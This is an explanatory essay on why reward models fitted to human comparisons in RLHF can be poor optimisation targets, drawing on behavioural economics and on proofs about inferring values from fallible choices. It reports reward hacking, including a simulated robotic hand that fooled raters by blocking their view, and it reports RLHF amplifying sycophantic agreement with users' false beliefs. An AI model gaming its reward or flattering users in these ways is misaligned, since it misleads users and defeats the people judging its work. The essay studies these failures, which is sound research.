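# When a good descriptive model of human preferences is a bad thing to optimise

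## Predicting what people prefer and deciding what to train for

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's answers. Developers fit it to human judgments about which answers are better, then train the system to produce answers that score highly. They use it mainly on the language models behind chatbots, for qualities such as tone and helpfulness that nobody can write down as a rule or check with a program. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

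The procedure assumes that a function which predicts people's choices well is also a good thing to maximise. This assumption can fail because the reward model may be wrong about answers unlike those it was fitted on, or because it may accurately predict human judgments that are themselves mistaken.

Before any of this training, a language model simply continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had learned only to predict the next word, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other further training, gave only his name and dates of office.

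RLHF is now one of several stages in that further training. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, put it last of eight because they see a real risk of reward hacking, meaning that the score rises without a matching rise in quality. Mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, come early. Despite that risk, the preference stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. The recipe needed no new human labels, but other developers still pay for them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, hired workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

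### From comparisons to scores

The people who supply the judgments are the raters. A rater sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with one answer recommending coffee and the other tea. To get from a pile of such choices to a score for each answer, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry formula:

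$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers, and *r* is the score. The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being picked; a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95. The first answer's score minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first. Because only this difference matters, adding ten to every score for a prompt changes no probability, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature".

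The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The developer adjusts its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the model, which means minimising −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. This loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

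A score fitted this way reflects how often an answer wins, which can differ from how much better it is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluator who always values type A actions at 1. Type B actions are worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise values them at 0. A wins most comparisons, although B has the higher expected reward.

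### From scores to a trained system

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the system that generates the answers.

RLHF proper changes the system. The literature calls the system in training the policy and treats it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, written π. The base policy is the same system before this stage. Training then aims at

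$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and grows as the policy becomes more likely to give answers that the base policy would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Developers have a practical reason to include such a penalty, since Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without one often end up producing nonsensical text.

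The objective has an exact solution, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) takes as its starting point. The best policy gives each answer its base probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. When β is large, the policy barely changes, but as β falls towards zero, all the probability shifts to the highest-scoring answer. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, but it shows the direction in which they change the policy.

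An answer's quality can affect either procedure only through *r*. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) accordingly treat a reward model as an optimisation target "rather than an accurate representation of human values".

### Typical answers and extreme ones

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, which is the share in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Lambert and Calandra (2023) report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models at the time usually reached at most 60 to 75 per cent. Disagreement between people probably explains part of the shortfall, since Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63 to 77 per cent among raters, or between raters and researchers.

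Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define a reward model's accuracy by the true quality of answers, but add that in practice human labels are used instead. So wherever most raters make the same mistake, a reward model scores as more accurate if it makes that mistake too.

Accuracy is also an average, typically measured on comparisons between ordinary samples from the base policy, whereas optimisation searches for the highest score available. Suppose a reward model badly overrates the 1 per cent of base-policy answers that it scores highest, but ranks everything else correctly. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model loses at most two points of accuracy. If best-of-n sampling draws a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of them is overrated is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent.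 An overrated answer wins whenever one is drawn, so a defect that barely lowers measured accuracy determines the output most of the time.

This argument has a limit, because optimisation can exploit a wrong score only if the policy produces the answer that receives it. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy and a single prompt, that wrong scores hardly affect training if the base policy is unlikely enough to produce the answers concerned. The maximum probability their guarantee allows shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may still cause harm in a longer one.

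Lambert and Calandra use the term "objective mismatch" for this gap between what a preference model is fitted to do and what later training requires of it. Its best-known symptom is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

### Extrapolation error and judgment error

When a bad answer gets a high score, the fault may lie with the reward model or with the raters.

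An extrapolation error is a mistake by the reward model about answers unlike those in its data. Raters would have rejected the answer, but they never saw anything like it. The clearest example is the nonsensical text that unpenalised training produces. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model can make such mistakes "even from correctly-labeled training data", because many different functions fit the same comparisons but disagree on other answers. They add that a reward model tends to be inaccurate on answers unlike its data, and a policy in training will produce such answers.

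An accurate reward model reproduces the raters' errors of judgment. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat renderings of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object instead of reaching for it. The raters approved because the two looked the same on the screen.

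One way to tell the errors apart is to show the optimised answers to fresh raters. If they dislike the answers, the reward model extrapolated badly; if they approve of false or harmful answers, the raters are at fault. Detecting the second error requires a measure other than approval, such as a known correct answer, but developers often have no such measure. Casper and colleagues note that developers commonly evaluate a reward model with the same signal they used to train it, human approval, so failures in training and evaluation tend to coincide. The errors can also combine, since an optimised answer may fool people whom ordinary answers would not.

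More comparisons of the same kind can reduce extrapolation error by ruling out functions that fit the data but go wrong elsewhere. They help most when they cover answers the policy has started to give, so developers often collect fresh labels partway through training. More comparisons also reduce the effect of careless slips, because a rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button at random narrows the gaps between scores without reversing their order. But they don't correct a mistake that most raters share. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which would make sense of people's observed choices, from normative preferences, which represent people's actual interests. Extra data identifies revealed preferences but doesn't show whether they match normative ones.

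### A 60 per cent majority for a false belief

Suppose a user's question contains a false belief. One answer agrees with the belief, the other corrects it, and 60 per cent of raters choose the one that agrees. A perfectly calibrated reward model, one whose probabilities match the real frequencies, gives the agreeing answer a 60 per cent chance of being chosen. That is a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, under the Bradley–Terry formula, and no other gap would predict the raters' choices better. More comparisons would only measure the false answer's popularity more precisely, to within about ten percentage points with a hundred comparisons and about one with ten thousand.

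A policy that always takes the higher-scored answer now agrees with the user every time. The KL penalty weakens the push towards agreement but doesn't reverse it. If the base policy gives each answer half the time, the exact solution agrees in 60 per cent of cases when β is 1, 69 per cent when β is 0.5, and 98 per cent when β is 0.1. Best-of-n picks the agreeing answer unless every draw is a correction, so with four draws it agrees 94 per cent of the time.

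Maximisation is not by itself the problem. If 60 per cent of raters had preferred the correction, the same steps would have produced a policy that corrects the user every time. Xiao and colleagues work through a similar case, a 51 to 49 split, but their worry is that a policy that maximises the score ignores the minority. They propose training the policy to match the proportions instead. That makes sense for a choice between coffee and tea, where nobody is mistaken, but with a false belief, a policy that matched the raters would still endorse it six times in ten.

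Shapira and colleagues looked for this tilt in public reward models. They took factual questions, added pressure from a user towards a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they applied best-of-n, sycophancy (agreement with the user's false belief) rose with *n* on those prompts and fell on the others. The tilt therefore predicted the effect of optimisation, which favoured the truth on most prompts. The measurement does not show whether the error began with the raters, who may have preferred agreement, or with the reward models, which may have learned to favour it from comparisons in which the agreeable answer also happened to be the better one.

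### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic studies of choice can establish that people sometimes choose what serves them badly, though these studies involve no reward model. Proofs show what must follow from stated assumptions. In simulations, researchers set the true values, so they can measure exactly how far the values inferred from fallible choices differ from them. Studies of preference labels can detect raters' mistakes, and the same mistakes in models fitted to those labels, before any optimisation begins.

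Experiments that optimise against a reward model show what happens as optimisation pressure increases. Many use a larger reward model as a stand-in for the truth, so they can reveal extrapolation error but not errors that the larger model shares with the raters. Researchers can separately test whether better prediction leads to better policies by comparing the accuracy of many reward models with the results of training on each. Trials that record both how much people approved of an answer and how well it served them show judgment error most directly. Records from products in use provide large samples and involve real stakes, but they reveal less about causes. Tests of remedies give indirect evidence, because if a remedy aimed at one of the errors improves the outcome, that error was probably causing some of the harm.

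## Economic studies of choices that misstate people's interests

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without asking what goes on in their minds. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that they prefer the first. As long as a person's purchases don't contradict one another, an economist can construct a utility function, which gives each basket a number, so that the person always appears to buy the highest-scoring basket they can afford. A reward model is constructed in a similar way from raters' comparisons, but it allows for some randomness in their choices.

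Samuelson's function describes choices. To measure welfare with it, economists must also assume that a higher score means a better outcome for the person. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) observe that economists almost always make this assumption when they analyse policy. They instead check whether revealed preferences, which fit the person's choices, match normative preferences, which reflect the person's interests.

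It is sometimes harmless to assume that people's choices reflect their interests. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a taste that nobody has grounds to correct. But when workers put all their retirement savings into their employer's shares, the choice probably reflects confusion about risk as well as whatever they want from retirement. In surveys, workers on average rate those shares as less risky than a diversified fund.

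### Five warning signs

Beshears and colleagues name five situations in which people's choices are especially likely to misstate their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. Much of their evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer.

The effect of passive choice is the largest they report. They describe four companies that changed the enrolment rules for their savings plans. When workers had to opt in, 25 to 43 per cent belonged to the plan after six months at the company. When workers were enrolled automatically and could opt out, 86 to 96 per cent did. The change raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points. If the workers hired before and after the change were alike, the default determined whether they belonged to the plan for at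 least half of them. Three of the four companies matched part of what workers saved, so many of those who stayed out under the old rule were giving up money.

Suppose an analyst had fitted a model to workers' choices at one of these companies before the change. The model would correctly predict that most new workers stay out, and an employer who maximised the model's score would keep them out. A model fitted after the change would be at least as accurate about the new workers, but maximising its score would lead to the opposite policy. Both models are accurate about the choices they describe, so neither involves an extrapolation error, yet the two policies can't both be best for the same typical worker.

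Complexity leads people to postpone a decision, avoid the option that is harder to understand, or misjudge its value. At the end of 2005, American savers could choose among 8,454 mutual funds. Beshears and colleagues cite a comparison of retirement plans in which participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds offered. This is only a correlation, but they also cite a more direct test. Two companies kept all the existing options but also offered unenrolled workers a single ready-made combination of contribution rate and investments, and participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points.

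People learn from experience to avoid some mistakes. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee lowers the chance of paying the same fee the following month by a third. Workers can't learn to save for retirement this way, because they discover the result decades later and can't try again. People also seem to learn little from others' misfortunes. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, their employees lost retirement savings held in company shares, but workers elsewhere barely reduced their holdings of their own employers' stock.

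Marketing can also lead people to choose against their interests. Some funds that track the same index of 500 large American companies charge about ten times as much as others, and differences in customer service don't explain the gap. Beshears and colleagues are more cautious about soft drinks, because someone who prefers Pepsi in a blind tasting but enjoys drinking Coke from a Coke bottle may not be making a mistake.

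These findings apply only partly to raters. A rater makes an active choice in every comparison, so the effect of enrolment defaults has no direct counterpart. Complexity and missing feedback are more relevant, since a rater may have to judge an answer on an unfamiliar subject and will rarely learn what happened to someone who relied on it.

### Preferences that change with the moment

The remaining warning sign, the timing of costs and benefits, can make one person reveal two opposite preferences. Economists often model this with two numbers, δ and β. Each period of delay multiplies the weight of a reward or cost by δ, and any delay at all multiplies it once more by β. Rewards and costs now, one period away and two periods away therefore have weights of 1, βδ and βδ². When β is below 1, the person is present-biased, meaning they give extra weight to whatever happens now.

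Beshears and colleagues take β = ½ and δ = 1, and consider an investment that costs 4 units of utility and returns 6 one period later. Its value depends on when the person considers it:

$$\text{planned ahead: } -\tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(6)=+1 \qquad\qquad \text{at the moment of action: } -4+\tfrac12(6)=-1$$

When the person plans the investment, its cost and benefit both lie in the future, so β halves both and the investment looks worthwhile. When the time comes to invest, the cost is immediate and counts in full, while β still halves the benefit. The person therefore never invests unless something binds them to the plan. A model with the right β and δ predicts both the plan and the failure to follow it, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the person would be better off investing.

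Ownership, like timing, can shift a valuation. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran with students. One group chose between a coffee mug and money at a range of prices. The other group received a mug first and then said whether they would sell it at each of the same prices. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, a mug or some money, but the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The experimenters assigned students to the groups at random, so a difference in taste is unlikely to explain the gap. The usual explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. As Infante and colleagues point out, this explains the gap but doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

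Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch.

The workers who misjudged their employer's shares held a false belief that evidence about risk could correct. The students with the mugs and the workers choosing snacks may not have believed anything false, so it is much less clear what correcting their choices would involve.

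### Six ways to estimate people's interests

Beshears and colleagues still treat behaviour as evidence. They describe six methods for estimating normative preferences and recommend using them together, because each has weaknesses.

One method is to remove the default and require an active decision. When a company told new employees to state by a deadline whether they wanted to join the retirement plan, about 95 per cent did so. Enrolment was between the opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to the opt-out rate. *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Laibson, 2010) gives rounded participation figures for a typical company after one year: 40 per cent when workers must opt in, 50 per cent with a much simpler form, 70 per cent with an active choice and 90 per cent with automatic enrolment. Laibson presents all four as accurate descriptions of behaviour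 and asks which is the normative preference. Active choice is appealing because it removes inertia, but people who must choose can still be confused or impatient.

Two other methods give more weight to people who are likely to know what they are doing. "Asymptotic choice" relies on what people do after long experience, as with the credit-card holders who learned to avoid fees. "Informed preferences" are those of experts, or of consumers with substantial training, since a little instruction is not enough. A two-page survey explaining the employer's matching contribution failed to persuade non-participants to enrol, although they were old enough to withdraw the money without penalty, so the match was free money.

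Researchers can also aggregate many people's choices. If individual errors are random and average out to roughly zero, researchers can learn something about typical interests from the typical choice. Beshears and colleagues cite employer shares as a case where this probably fails, because the errors lean in one direction. Pooling raters' comparisons doesn't cancel errors of that kind either.

Another way to learn about people's interests is to ask them. In the United States, 70 per cent of smokers said that they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying unsuccessfully to quit. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Some people report a similar conflict about the time they spend online. Economists have traditionally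 dismissed such statements because, unlike choices, they have no consequences. Beshears and colleagues would not take them at face value either, but they think it would be strange to infer someone's interests without considering that person's own view.

### Why a better fit does not identify interests

The sixth method, structural estimation, comes closest to what an engineer might hope to do with a reward model. The researcher writes a model of behaviour that includes both people's aims and their mistakes, and estimates its parameters from data. The researcher then uses a separate set of normative axioms to determine which parameters represent the person's interests and which represent errors.

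Suppose two economists agree that β is ½ and δ is 1 in the investment example. One adopts the axiom that present bias is an error and replaces β with 1, so the investment is worth −4 + 6 = +2 at the moment of action and the person should make it. The other regards the person's impatience as legitimate and keeps the value of −1. Both predict the same behaviour from the same fitted model, so more data on this person's choices cannot show which of them is right. A better estimate of β could only change the size of their disagreement.

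Laibson makes this separation explicit in a five-step procedure. The economist writes a behavioural model, estimates it and confirms that it explains the observations. The economist then makes separate assumptions about how the model relates to normative preferences, and finally designs institutions that serve those preferences, given how people will behave. Laibson separates the fourth step because "normative debates can't be settled with only empirical evidence". Disagreement about the normative standard may still be small in practice. For present bias, Laibson lists several candidate standards, including the preferences people express in advance and equal weight on all periods, and says that most of them nearly coincide.

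Even the behavioural part can be ambiguous. As Beshears and colleagues explain, a household that saves little may care little about the future and correctly foresee its medical bills, or it may care a lot about the future but underestimate those bills. Both explanations fit the same savings, and computer scientists have since proved that this ambiguity arises more generally.

Infante and colleagues give a more detailed example of a model that fits choices well without identifying an error. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician has the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical questions about risky treatments, but they are inconsistent with expected utility theory, in which a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed fitting the answers with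 cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better because it accounts for people overweighting or underweighting probabilities and disliking losses especially strongly. The physician would then replace the fitted distortions with the values expected utility theory requires and use the adjusted model to choose a treatment.

To test the idea, Infante and colleagues apply it to a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Both choices offer the same trade, which lowers the chance of winning at least $500,000 by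 one percentage point and adds a 10 per cent chance of winning $2.5 million. Someone who followed expected utility theory would therefore make the trade both times or neither time.

Prospect theory accommodates the common pattern with a function *w* that converts each stated probability into a decision weight. The pattern can occur if

$$w(1.00)-w(0.99) \;>\; w(0.11)-w(0.10)$$

by a sufficient margin, which means that the step from near-certainty to certainty feels larger than the step from 10 to 11 per cent. Most estimates of *w* have this property, so the theory fits well. Bleichrodt and colleagues' method treats the curvature of *w* as a mistake to correct. But the people who made these choices had just read the exact probabilities, and it is implausible that they believed different ones. Infante and colleagues conclude that these people only chose as if they held false beliefs. The label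 "error" comes from the decision to treat expected utility theory as the standard, and the quality of the fit provides no support for that decision.

### Ranking options by choices that hold across framings

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid any appeal to hidden preferences by defining welfare in terms of choice. They hold that choices can guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Bernheim traces this view to the origins of revealed preference theory.

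Their method separates the options from what they call ancillary conditions: features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a policymaker regards as irrelevant to its merits. Examples are the time at which a person chooses, the order or wording of the options, and which option is the default. One option is then unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the worse one when the better one is available, under any of these conditions. In symbols,

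$$x\,P^{*}\,y \quad\text{if}\quad y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every situation } (X,d) \text{ in which } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both in } X$$

where *X* is the set of options, *d* is the ancillary condition and *C*(*X*, *d*) contains whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that a series of unambiguous improvements under this ranking can't lead back to its starting point. They also prove that any other ranking that never contradicts the person's choices draws fewer distinctions. The ranking matches ordinary revealed preference when choices are fully consistent, and nearly matches it when inconsistencies are small.

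The drawback is that many pairs of options remain unranked. For example, a person might value a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, but at $7.12 when selling it. The mug ranks above $2 because this person would take or keep it in both situations, and $8 ranks above the mug because they would take the money in both. The mug and $5 are unranked, since the person would keep a mug they already owned but take the money if they had to choose. The present-biased person's investment is unranked too. Asking that person in advance which decision should count doesn't help, because the answer would be another choice made at a distance, and the dispute is about whether to trust such choices.

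Bernheim and Rangel work out how much remains unranked for present-biased people when every possible way of making the decision counts. To test whether one stream of consumption ranks above another, future benefits in the first are multiplied by the present-bias factor β once for each period of delay, while those in the second are multiplied by it only once. The first ranks higher only if it still has the greater value. With daily periods, β = 0.95 and no other discounting (δ = 1), a benefit thirty days away must be about 4.7 times as large, in utility, as one available today to rank higher. A benefit a year away must be more than a hundred million times as large. With numbers like these, Bernheim and Rangel therefore expect the criterion to be informative about short-term procrastination but not about retirement, where much of the evidence of misstated interests comes from.

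Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices that people made without properly understanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. This does not show that they want to be hit, so Bernheim and Rangel would disregard the choice and rely on situations in which the pedestrian notices the traffic. They allow evidence from outside the choices themselves to justify an exclusion, such as a simple test showing that the person had missed a critical fact. By this standard, a rater's choice of a false answer is suspect if the rater did not realise it was false, but there is no reason to discard the choice if the rater knew and liked the answer anyway.

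### The dispute over purified preferences

Many behavioural economists have wanted a more complete ranking than this, so they try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. This approach is called preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it models a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use the approach assume that a person has a consistent set of preferences which would appear if the errors went away, though they don't literally believe in an inner agent.

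Infante and colleagues test this assumption with the cafeteria example that Sunstein and Thaler made famous in their work on nudges. A customer called Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of the fruit and the pleasure of eating the cake, but these facts may not determine how much pleasure is worth giving up for better health. If they don't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by following an inclination towards whatever is at the front of the counter. In that case, Joe's inconsistency doesn't prove that his reasoning is faulty, and there may be no purified preference to recover.

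The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification, replied that purification requires no inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman considers this enough evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and that he would really prefer the fruit.

*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) replies to Hausman by considering the same man, Joe, in two settings. In front of the mirror, Joe thinks about his waistline and regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks about his hunger and the value of small pleasures and spontaneity, and he might have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had brought too little money for the cake. Hausman needs a reason to treat Joe's view at the mirror, rather than his view in the cafeteria, as the authority on his interests. Joe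 can't supply one, because his view of which setting reflects his true self may also depend on where he is when asked.

They are equally doubtful about Hausman's suggestion that researchers elicit preferences in an unbiased setting. For some pairs of options, people systematically pick one when they choose directly but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately, and neither procedure is obviously the biased one.

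This reply works against anyone who treats regret at a single moment as proof. It is weaker when a person expresses the same wish in many settings, acts on it when temptation is distant, and holds no relevant false beliefs. Hausman also claims less than many economists do, since he treats preferences as evidence about well-being rather than as what well-being consists of.

A later philosophical defence of purification does without the inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, meaning that a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, regardless of the mental process that produced them. On this account, purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of the person whose attitudes are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, knows that the choice is up to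 him, and still intends to take the cake. His attitudes would be coherent if he intended to take the fruit instead.

The objection that no psychological theory supports an inner rational agent does not apply to this account, which makes no claim about psychology. But coherence alone does not determine which of Joe's intentions should give way. He would be just as coherent if he kept the intention to eat cake and gave up the intention to stay healthy. The defence breaks this tie with the general knowledge that health is usually good for people. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about welfare from outside Joe's own preferences. Coherence also gives no reason to correct a Joe who values both health and small pleasures and has never resolved to put one above the other.

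### What remains without a context-free preference

Some judgements about people's interests are possible even if no single set of preferences lies beneath their inconsistent choices. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of the case against purification but defends Bernheim and Rangel's ranking. In her account, people start with desires about the features of an option, such as its taste, healthiness and cost, and form an overall preference only when they have to choose. Often these desires are too imprecise to determine a choice, so the context decides it. When someone chooses differently in different contexts without misunderstanding the options, Thoma concludes that neither option may be determinately better for them. When they choose the same option in every context, it probably serves their desires better. The gaps in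 the ranking then reflect real indeterminacy in what is good for the person, and an analyst who filled them would be adding precision that the person's desires lack.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* concludes, more pessimistically, that there may be no general method for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices. Purifying preferences requires assuming that true preferences do not depend on context, which is hard to justify for people whose behaviour does depend on it.

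Some energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that economists may reasonably call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of how customers see them. They would also allow the physician to impose consistency on the unconscious patient's answers, provided that everyone treats the result as a simplification needed for a decision and not as a discovery about what the patient really wanted. Beshears and colleagues propose that governments advise people, without compelling them, when the different measures of their interests tend to agree, and stop advising when the measures conflict. Retirement saving often meets the condition for advice, since active choices, stated wishes and the behaviour of experienced workers all point towards saving more than people do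 under an opt-in rule.

For reward models, these arguments limit what can count as a judgment error. If raters prefer a false answer because they don't know it is false, their choice can be judged against the truth, which doesn't depend on their approval. But if they prefer a blunt answer under one set of instructions and a gentle one under another, there may be no error, and a developer who uses only one set has chosen a standard, perhaps without noticing. The resulting comparisons could be perfectly consistent, and the reward model could be highly accurate on new ones collected under the same instructions. The conflict would appear only if raters compared the same pairs of answers under the other instructions.

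## Proofs and simulations on inferring values from fallible choices

A person's behaviour depends on what they value and on how they turn those values into choices, including any mistakes they make on the way. Computer scientists write this as

$$b = p(R)$$

where *R* gives the value of each thing the person might do, *p* is the choice model, and *b* is the resulting behaviour, meaning what the person does in every situation. An analyst who wants to help this person sees *b* and needs *R*, but doesn't know *p* either. The attempt to recover *R* goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a reward to behaviour. Fitting a reward model to raters' comparisons is a simple case in which the behaviour consists of picking one of two answers.

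Economists who use structural estimation make a normative assumption about which part of *p* is error. Researchers have used proofs to study how much an analyst could learn without that assumption, and how far off the inferred values can be when the assumed *p* is slightly wrong. Simulations help with the second question because researchers choose the simulated people's values and mistakes, so they can compare the inferred values with the true ones, which nobody can do with certainty for a real person.

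### Boltzmann-rational choice

The most common assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, but not always. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s* as proportional to an exponential, which in full is

$$P(a \mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total value the person can expect after choosing *a*, and β is the rationality parameter. It is unrelated to the KL penalty and the present-bias factor, which are also written β. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the scores multiplied by β.

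The parameter β reflects anything that makes choices less reliable without biasing them in any particular direction, such as distraction, haste or misclicks. It also depends on the unit in which the analyst measures value, since doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every value. Reward modelling usually fixes β at 1, so differences between scores reflect both how reliably raters choose and how strongly they prefer one answer. A small gap between two scores may therefore mean that raters saw little difference between the answers, or that they saw a large difference and chose carelessly.

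The formula always makes the better option the more likely choice, so no positive β can account for systematic mistakes. When most raters prefer a false answer, as in the earlier 60 per cent example, the false answer gets the higher score, and changing β only changes the size of the gap.

### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

More data would not remove this difficulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the analyst already knows what a person would do in every situation. The analyst can therefore predict the person perfectly, but must still separate the person's values from their mistakes. They prove that behaviour alone places no restriction on the values, because some choice model connects any behaviour to any values. The proof takes one line, since a choice model can produce the same behaviour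 regardless of the values it receives.

Consider a woman who cycles to work every day. At least three explanations fit everything she does:

| How she chooses | What she values |
|---|---|
| She takes the option with the highest value | 1 for cycling, 0 for anything else |
| She takes the option with the lowest value | −1 for cycling, 0 for anything else |
| She cycles whatever her values are | 0 for everything |

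An assistant that accepted the first explanation would keep her bicycle in repair, and one that accepted the second would get rid of it. Choosing the wrong explanation can cause a large loss in value. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the gap in true value between the best available policy and the one the assistant follows. Whatever policy it follows, some values compatible with the woman's behaviour would make its regret at least half the worst possible.

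Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out any of the three in the table, because all three are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the choice model and the values. Running the choice model on the values reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three explanations are hardly any longer than that description. The first, for instance, adds only an instruction to assign a value of 1 to whatever the person does.

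Suppose the analyst found the correct choice model and the correct values. Reversing the sign of every value, and having the choice model reverse the signs back, gives a second explanation that predicts the same behaviour. Written as a program, it is only a couple of minus signs longer than the first, so the analyst can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

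The argument depends on using a reasonably ordinary programming language, because one could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is much more complex than the three in the table, because it has to state how strong each human bias is and where it applies. For example, one well-known experiment found that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The reversal of signs does not depend on this conjecture.

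Nobody would seriously propose that a person pursues the opposite of what they want. The reason for dismissing the idea is an assumption about how choices relate to values, which no observation of choices could have supplied. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and are fairly optimistic about them. People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few modest assumptions about values and choice, data could settle the rest.

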